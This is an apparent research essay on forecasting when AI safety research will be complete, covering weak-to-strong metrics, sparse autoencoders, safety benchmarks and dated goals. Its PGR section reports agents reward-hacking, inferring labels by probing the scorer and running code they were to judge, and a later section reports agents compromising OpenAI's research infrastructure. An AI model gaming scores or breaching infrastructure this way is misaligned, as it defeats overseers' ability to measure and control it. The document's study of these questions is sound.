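On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2, which was released four years earlier. With the weakest supervisor, the median fraction recovered was only about 0.25, but Burns and colleagues raised it to nearly 0.8 by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers. Students usually recovered only about 0.1 of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, a task that developers rely on to train assistants. The research group EleutherAI later repeated the language experiments with other models and found that students recovered some of the gap on all but four datasets.

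In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a similar preference task to AI agents. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000.

The 2023 and 2026 results used different models and data, so they are not a true series. But extending a line from 0.1 to 0.23 would have put full recovery around 2040, and the agents nearly reached it within a week. Linear extrapolation is more accurate with hours of work instead of dates. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they took 112 hours to reach 0.23, and at that pace the other 0.74 would take about 360 hours. The agents took 800 hours. They finished sooner because nine of them worked in parallel around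 the clock, not because they made more progress per hour.

#### What a PGR of 0.97 leaves out

Some of the 0.97 may not carry over to other settings. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. They also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. On a coding task, some ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The agents' best method worked on new mathematics and coding data, but another, which had reached 0.78, improved one of Anthropic's production models by half a point, which is within the noise.

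The denominator can also distort the fraction. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a method that raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 75.2% to 81.5% and PGR from 0.07 to 1.205. PGR exceeded 1 because the student outperformed the copy that had the correct labels. The figures imply that the supervisor and that copy were only 5.6 points apart, so each point of accuracy changed PGR by 0.18. A stronger student can also lower PGR. Burns and colleagues found that PGR on chess puzzles fell as the student grew and the supervisor stayed the same.

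The biggest limitation is that calculating PGR requires the correct labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge researchers won't have these for tasks people can't evaluate, which are the tasks the method is for. They also warn that today's experiments may be too easy. The strong models have read a lot of human writing, so human-level answers may be easier to draw out of them than superhuman ones. Future models may also be much better at imitating their supervisors' mistakes. A PGR of 1 would show that a method works in these experiments, but researchers would still have to argue that it works on the real problem.

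### Explaining a model's internals

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. One of its main tools has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and then rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few of them. Researchers hope that each feature will match something a person can understand, such as a place or a tone of voice. They often measure success by explained variance,

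1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (total variation in the activity),

which is 1 when the features reproduce the activity exactly.

The share of variance explained can be far from the share of the model that anyone has understood. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four sparse autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the features. This can happen because many different sets of features can describe the same data. For example, any location can be given as distances north and east, or equally well as distances north-east and north-west. If the true features are north and east, the second description reproduces every location perfectly but contains neither of them. Limiting an autoencoder to a few features at a time is supposed to favour the true ones, but doesn't guarantee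 that it finds them.

It is hard to test whether early progress on this measure predicted later progress, because scores depend on which model researchers study and how many features they allow at once. Newer designs reproduced activity better with the same number of features, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks researchers care about. The related paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that simple methods gave similar results on several tasks where sparse autoencoders had looked promising.

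In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt the detectors had not seen in training. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's activity directly. The team said it was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for the moment. Two of its members also worked on Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, so the two negative results aren't fully independent. Even so, a forecaster who tracked reconstruction would have seen steady improvement up to the point where a leading team cut back.

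### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety score can also rise because models are getting better at everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, which was the first principal component of the models' results on a dozen capability benchmarks. This weighted combination captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then correlated the models' ranking by capability score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

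| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions on long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses despite the jailbreak | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
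| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. QuALITY is in the table because researchers had used it to test ways of supervising models. They had also used GPQA for this, and its correlation with capability was 78%. Models have since saturated GPQA Diamond, but that doesn't show that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Ren and colleagues class Chatbot Arena ratings as an alignment benchmark, while Pimpale and colleagues used the same ratings to measure general ability.

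A small change in the measure can decide which group a benchmark falls into. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and another 90% of the time, and each model's confidence in every answer matches its accuracy. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second because it also rewards accuracy. On a broad exam, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 95.5% with the Brier score but only 20.1% with calibration error alone.

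#### What this does to a forecast

If a safety score rises with capability, a forecaster can predict it from the general trend, possibly quite well, but will learn little about the safety research from the predicted date. Suppose a score rises from 50 to 70 in two years and the target is 90. Under the linear rule, the score will reach the target in two more years. But if the more capable models would have scored 66 without the safety research done in those two years, that research added only four of the 20 points. At that pace, safety research would need ten years to add the remaining 20 points without further gains from capability.

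If the score falls as capability grows, safety research has to raise it faster than capability growth lowers it. Suppose a benchmark has 60 points to go and research adds 15 a year. If capability growth subtracts 5 a year, the benchmark will be complete in six years. If it subtracts 10, completion will take 12 years, and if it subtracts 15, the score will never rise. A modest error in the capability forecast can therefore double the predicted completion time or make it infinite.

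The correlations alone aren't enough for these calculations, because they compare rankings and don't measure how many points a score gains or loses. On MACHIAVELLI, which tests for harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text adventure games, the correlation was −50%, yet scores barely differed between models.

#### Whether the gains are real

A gain in safety can be real even if it comes from greater capability. A model that knows more will repeat fewer falsehoods, and its users benefit whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They say that if a benchmark measures a real safety property and its scores rise with capability, more capable models will probably have more of that property, so safety researchers should work on problems that bigger models won't fix. They add that overall risk may still rise, because the same models also know more about weapons.

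The correlation might also exist partly because the developers with the most capable models do the most safety training. This probably isn't the main explanation, at least for TruthfulQA, because its correlation was still 70% among base models, which haven't yet been trained to be assistants.

Newer work has tried to separate safety progress from capability gains. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on AI agents that searched for training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. It measured "safety headroom closed", the fraction of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score that a method closes. The agents' methods raised safety scores while preserving capability, so greater capability doesn't explain the gains. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and the model it produced was still safer in a separate audit with longer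 conversations. This is much better evidence of safety progress than a rising TruthfulQA score. But the denominator covers only the ten failures the researchers chose, so a method could close all of the headroom without reducing any other failure.

### A list from 2016

The best-known early list is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in June 2016. It sets out five problems and illustrates them with a cleaning robot.

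| Problem | Example | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocking over a vase to clean faster | Reformulated as harmful behaviour by language models |
| Reward hacking | Covering up a mess instead of cleaning it | Open |
| Scalable oversight | Learning what to throw away when people can rarely check | Reformulated as supervising models that know more than people |
| Safe exploration | Trying out a wet mop on an electrical socket | Mostly dropped as a separate heading |
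| Distributional shift | Using habits from an office in a factory | Partly overtaken by general progress |

These labels are debatable, but it would be hard to call any of the five closed. Wen and colleagues' agents clearly engaged in reward hacking, and when the researchers tried to block it, the agents found new tricks. The meaning of scalable oversight has drifted, and Ren and colleagues report that people increasingly use the term for methods that improve models' mathematics. On distributional shift, they found that accuracy on a set of unusually difficult natural photographs had a 98% correlation with accuracy on ordinary ones. Improvements in image models had largely solved that test without special safety work. Neither Ren and colleagues' survey nor Rando and colleagues' review of attacks and defences has a separate section on safe exploration.

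The linear rule gives very different answers here, depending on how the forecaster counts partly solved problems and problems that researchers rarely list any more. If none of the five problems is closed after ten years, the rule gives no completion date. Counting distributional shift as half closed makes the list 10% complete, which implies 100 years in total to finish it. Also counting safe exploration as finished, because few people still list it, raises progress to 30% and cuts the total to 33 years.

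The list of problems has also grown. Rando and colleagues review six areas, including jailbreaks, hidden instructions that hijack a model, and models that resist harmful retraining. None of the six was among the 2016 headings. If researchers had solved all five of the original problems, adding these six would cut the fraction complete to 5/11, or 45%. Rando and colleagues also find that researchers struggle to define success in all six areas, so it is no easier to tell when the newer problems are solved.

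### Problems that need a verdict

Some agendas, such as eliciting latent knowledge, have neither a score nor a list to measure progress by. Paul Christiano and colleagues posed this problem in 2022. A solution must get a superhuman model to report the information it has learned, even under worst-case assumptions. A single convincing counterexample refutes a proposed solution, so a method that works in 95% of cases doesn't mean the problem is 95% solved.

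This kind of problem resembles a mathematical conjecture, where it makes more sense to estimate the chance of a solution each year than the fraction completed. But safety researchers have no similar record of solved problems on which to base that estimate, and they may disagree about whether a solution works or whether the problem matters. Ren and colleagues, for example, consider the theoretical tradition behind such problems counterproductive as a guide to machine-learning research.

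Experts could agree in advance on what evidence would settle a question, which would at least give forecasters a defined endpoint. Wen and colleagues expect this kind of work to become the bottleneck as agents take over the experiments. If they are right, AI could finish the scored parts of an agenda within months, and a forecaster who extrapolated from those parts would badly underestimate the time needed for the rest.

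## What happened to dated goals and forecasts for safety research?

Companies and researchers have put dates on safety work even when they couldn't measure how much of it remained. OpenAI's best-known deadline is July 2027, but after ten months the company disbanded the team responsible for meeting it. OpenAI has since met a dated goal for automating AI research, which had a much easier completion criterion.

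### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to solve the main technical problems of superintelligence alignment within four years. Superintelligence alignment means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use a huge amount of computing power to have it work on the rest of the problem.

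OpenAI gave no measurements to support its four-year goal. It cited promising early experiments and "increasingly useful metrics for progress", but no results on those metrics. Solving the problem included convincing the machine-learning and safety communities that it had been solved, so success depended partly on their judgment. OpenAI also expected to add entirely new research areas, so nobody could say what would count as a quarter of the work. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's cofounder Ilya Sutskever, said in an interview that year that he didn't know how to align a vastly smarter system, but he thought aligning the next generation of models was a much easier problem.

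The team published its weak-to-strong experiments in December 2023, five months after the announcement. The experiments recovered about half of the performance gap on language tasks and about a tenth on chatbot preferences. If the work began with the announcement, the linear rule gives a completion date of May 2024 from the first result and September 2027 from the second. The later date is close to OpenAI's deadline only by coincidence, because neither result measures how much of superintelligence alignment the team had solved.

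OpenAI had also promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), about six people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to that. One said OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth year. Under these readings, the team should have used about 17%, 4% or 1% of the July 2023 total after ten months. We therefore can't tell from the allocation alone whether OpenAI was behind schedule, but managers also routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips.

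Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining staff. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research. Kahn reports that OpenAI's leaders then described an approach that focused much more on testing models under development than on theoretical methods for future ones.

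By December 2026, 41 of the goal's 48 months had passed. In September, OpenAI acknowledged in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it didn't yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself and stays aligned. OpenAI will therefore probably miss the goal. That won't show whether four years was a reasonable estimate, because for most of the period the project lacked the team and computing power that the plan assumed.

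### Amodei's target for interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gave two dates for progress in interpretability, or understanding the inside of AI models. He set a goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within 5–10 years, or by 2030–2035, it would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. Both dates can be right if the later one is for a more demanding standard. But Amodei also thought that extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so he may have chosen the earlier date because Anthropic would need the tools by then.

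The essay gives one figure that a forecaster could use to calculate how much of the work is complete. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those numbers, the search was about 3% complete. Anthropic had started its interpretability work on language models about four years earlier, so under the linear rule the work would take 133 years in total and finish in the 2150s. On a logarithmic scale, 30 million is 83% of the way from one to a billion, so the work would finish in late 2025.

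Neither date is useful. The figure of a billion is a guess, and Amodei acknowledges that even a complete list of concepts wouldn't show how to use them to reduce risk. Anthropic had also run an experiment much closer to the target, in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some found interpretability tools useful.

Repeating that experiment with many different flaws would give the fraction detected. However, if a team found all 20 planted flaws, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident during training.

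Anthropic has until the end of December 2026 on the strictest reading of "by 2027", and another year on a looser one. The target doesn't define "reliably", "most" or "model problems", so people could disagree about whether the same results met it. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a response to the essay, also casts doubt on the approach, arguing against expecting highly reliable safeguards from interpretability. Its author previously held the view it criticises.

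### OpenAI's automated research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and on 6 September 2026 it announced that it had reached that goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

This definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human help. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 35% of such tasks unaided. OpenAI met the goal as it had defined it, but would have missed it if the definition had required the system to finish most half-day tasks alone. OpenAI also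 judged the result itself, whereas the Superalignment team would have had to convince outside researchers.

OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The table extrapolates from OpenAI's estimates of the share of tasks that agents complete unaided, counting 90% as completion.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 | 90% on raw scores | 90% on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
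| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | November 2027 | February 2028 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | March 2028 | January 2028 |

All four dates fit OpenAI's target surprisingly well. But an agent that completes 90% of half-day tasks may not be able to do a researcher's job, which also requires choosing problems and pursuing them for months. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal share of its agents' work.

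The success rates may also have risen partly because researchers changed what they delegated. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that agents failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task and agents never improved at either, increasing the share of training-run checks from zero to 39% would raise overall success from 25% to 46%. The real change in tasks was probably much less extreme, but OpenAI can't say how much of the improvement came from it.

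The 2023 plan relied on an automated alignment researcher to help finish the work by July 2027, but OpenAI's 2028 target for having an automated researcher is eight months after that deadline.

### When researchers expect to finish

Few safety researchers seem to have forecast when their own work would be done. In summer 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss the future of AI safety. They forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person, would arrive. They then tried to forecast when alignment would be solved, but very few of them had ever analysed the question. The few who gave forecasts expected a solution by 2037.

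A later calculation modelled the date when alignment would be solved as a bell curve centred on 2037, with a standard deviation of ten years. Comparing this curve with a public forecast for AGI gave a 59% chance that alignment would be solved first. The standard deviation was only illustrative, and it implies a 7% chance that someone had already solved alignment before the meeting.

The people who made this calculation also suggested a test for whether the problem had been solved. A panel of 15 recognised experts would estimate the chance that a proposed solution would make advanced AI improve human life over the following five years, assuming no malicious use. The solution would pass if their average estimate exceeded a threshold, such as 75%, 85% or 95%. This would give forecasters a definite event to predict, although replacing a few panel members could change the result without any new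 research.

In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. On a five-point agreement scale, respondents generally disagreed that "alignment research is on track to solve alignment" (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Most didn't expect AGI within five years, so their pessimism didn't depend on a very early date.

The statement has no date, although Berg and colleagues interpret the answers as being about solving alignment before AGI. They recruited almost everyone through a post on the forum LessWrong, and only about 40% of respondents had been involved in the field for two years or more, so many were judging its pace from a short period. AE Studio also wants to pursue neglected approaches to alignment and used the result to argue for them.

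Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability. Berg and colleagues suspect this is because progress there is easier to see and measure. If so, a forecast based on the most popular areas would probably be too optimistic for the field as a whole.

A newer survey, from February 2026, covers leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields before a summit on existential risk. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, and a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. These answers show how worried respondents were, but not when they expected safety research to be finished.

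#### An estimate of 10–20% complete

*How hard a problem is alignment* compares the person-years needed for alignment with those spent on past projects, and judges alignment harder than developing steam engines but probably easier than the Apollo programme. It guesses that the work is about 10–20% done and not on track to finish in time.

If the ten years of work since the 2016 list of concrete problems represent 10–20% of the total, finishing would take 50–100 years from 2016 at a constant pace. But by a rough count from the early 2020s, the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety had grown from about five to 150 in ten years, or about 40% a year. If that growth continues and every person-year is equally useful, cumulative effort will reach five times its current level in about five years and ten times in about seven, which would put the finish between 2031 and 2033.

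The essay proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate. Growth of 80% a year instead of 40% would cut the seven years to about five. Some researchers doubt that more people would speed up the work this much. They argue that newcomers mostly join existing agendas and take up experienced researchers' time, so the average person-year becomes less useful as the field grows.

### Are current methods already enough?

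By 2026, some researchers thought most of the work on alignment was done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

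Dalrymple's estimate fell by about 85%. It could have fallen because researchers solved part of the problem or because the problem turned out to be easier than he had thought, so the drop doesn't measure how much of alignment is complete. Transformer reports that current models are more aligned than he had expected.

The optimists' main argument is that language models learn a lot about human values from human writing, so developers don't have to teach those values from scratch. They also point out that models have improved gradually, which lets developers find mistakes in one model and correct them in the next. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso concludes that models' intentions are basically becoming aligned, though he isn't fully convinced. In the forum version of the essay, some of his evidence is a prediction that models will accept correction if developers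 ask them to during training, and he asks Anthropic to check this.

Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve safeguards step by step. But he told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic also considers overseeing systems smarter than people the crucial problem. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says simple oversight methods have worked better than he expected, but he thinks many things will start to break once models are far beyond human ability.

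Both sides therefore accept much of the same evidence. The optimists extend the trend to stronger models, while the others expect a change that can't be predicted from the trend. A calculation shows why good results so far don't settle the disagreement. Suppose three possibilities are equally likely at the start, and the results had a 10% chance if current methods fail early and a 90% chance otherwise.

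| Possibility | Before the results | After the results |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods fail early | 33% | 5% |
| They work until models far surpass people, then fail | 33% | 47% |
| They keep working | 33% | 47% |

The results are a good reason to be more optimistic. But more results of the same kind can't make it more than 50% likely that the methods will keep working, because such results are equally likely under both remaining possibilities. Telling those possibilities apart requires tests on models that are better than their human supervisors.

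The two sides can also interpret the same failure differently. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and added restrictions. The incident fits Garriga-Alonso's argument that alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. But it also shows that current safeguards can fail before models are far beyond human ability, and the developer may not be able to recover from a similar failure by a much stronger model.

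Some of the disagreement is about how much effort people will put into safety. Greenblatt thinks the risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7% with international coordination and much more investment in safety. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't achieve it without regulation. Garriga-Alonso himself says the field would be in terrible shape if everyone quit now. So even if the methods are good enough, a forecast that safety research will succeed depends on people continuing to do it.

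### Does AI labour make past rates useless?

All the forecasts based on past effort assume that people do most of the research, which is becoming less true. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading when it completed most of a task under human supervision. The estimate relied partly on Claude's own ratings.

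There is some evidence that AI help has sped up capability research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, scores would have grown about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI help.

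The estimate is uncertain because it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, and because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a small experiment. It randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the benefit of a newer model on one well-defined task, not the benefit of AI across all research.

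If a research agenda has ten years of work left at its past pace, a single doubling of that pace cuts the time to five years. If the pace also doubles every year after that, the work takes only two and a half years. A forecaster can still start from the past rate, but the completion date depends mostly on whether the acceleration continues.

OpenAI's figures also don't directly measure how much time researchers save. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, delegating it to an agent takes 15 minutes, and checking the result takes 30. If the agent succeeds 23% of the time and the researcher redoes every failure, the average is 3.06 hours, slightly longer than working without the agent. At 46%, the average is 2.37 hours, a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Doubling the success rate can therefore turn an agent that saves no time into one that saves some, and the benefit is larger if researchers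 run many agents at once.

### Would safety research speed up as much?

Checking is likely to take longer in much of safety research. If checking takes 90 minutes instead of 30 in the same example, the average time at a 46% success rate is 3.37 hours, and delegation slows the researcher down. Checking is a burden even in mathematics. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts the day after releasing them, because a sign error undermined one argument and other work that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen others the same day. Research on whether a model is deceiving people has no proof checker to catch such errors.

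Some safety work could still speed up greatly. The agents that nearly closed the gap in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment took five days, and they had a score to optimise. But the parts of an agenda without a score would limit the overall speedup. Suppose experiments and coding make up 60% of the remaining time, and deciding what to test and whether to believe the results makes up 40%. Making experiments and coding ten times faster would speed up the whole agenda by only 2.2 times, and making them instant would speed it up by only 2.5 times.

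Capability research has bottlenecks of this kind too. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticised their agents' research judgement. But capability researchers can usually test an idea by whether it improves a model's scores, while a better safety score may not mean a safer model. This is a reason to expect AI to help capability research more than safety research. OpenAI hopes automated researchers will help solve alignment, but warns that safety may not keep pace and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

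Even an equal speed-up wouldn't help safety research finish first. If alignment needs ten more years at the old pace and AGI needs seven, doubling both rates cuts alignment to five years and AGI to three and a half. Alignment still finishes after AGI, and people have less time to respond.

One alternative is to slow capability research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that restricting one model may not be enough. In the week after new security restrictions on its Astra model, computing power for Astra-class training fell by 59% in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but increased training of other models offset about 85% of that drop.
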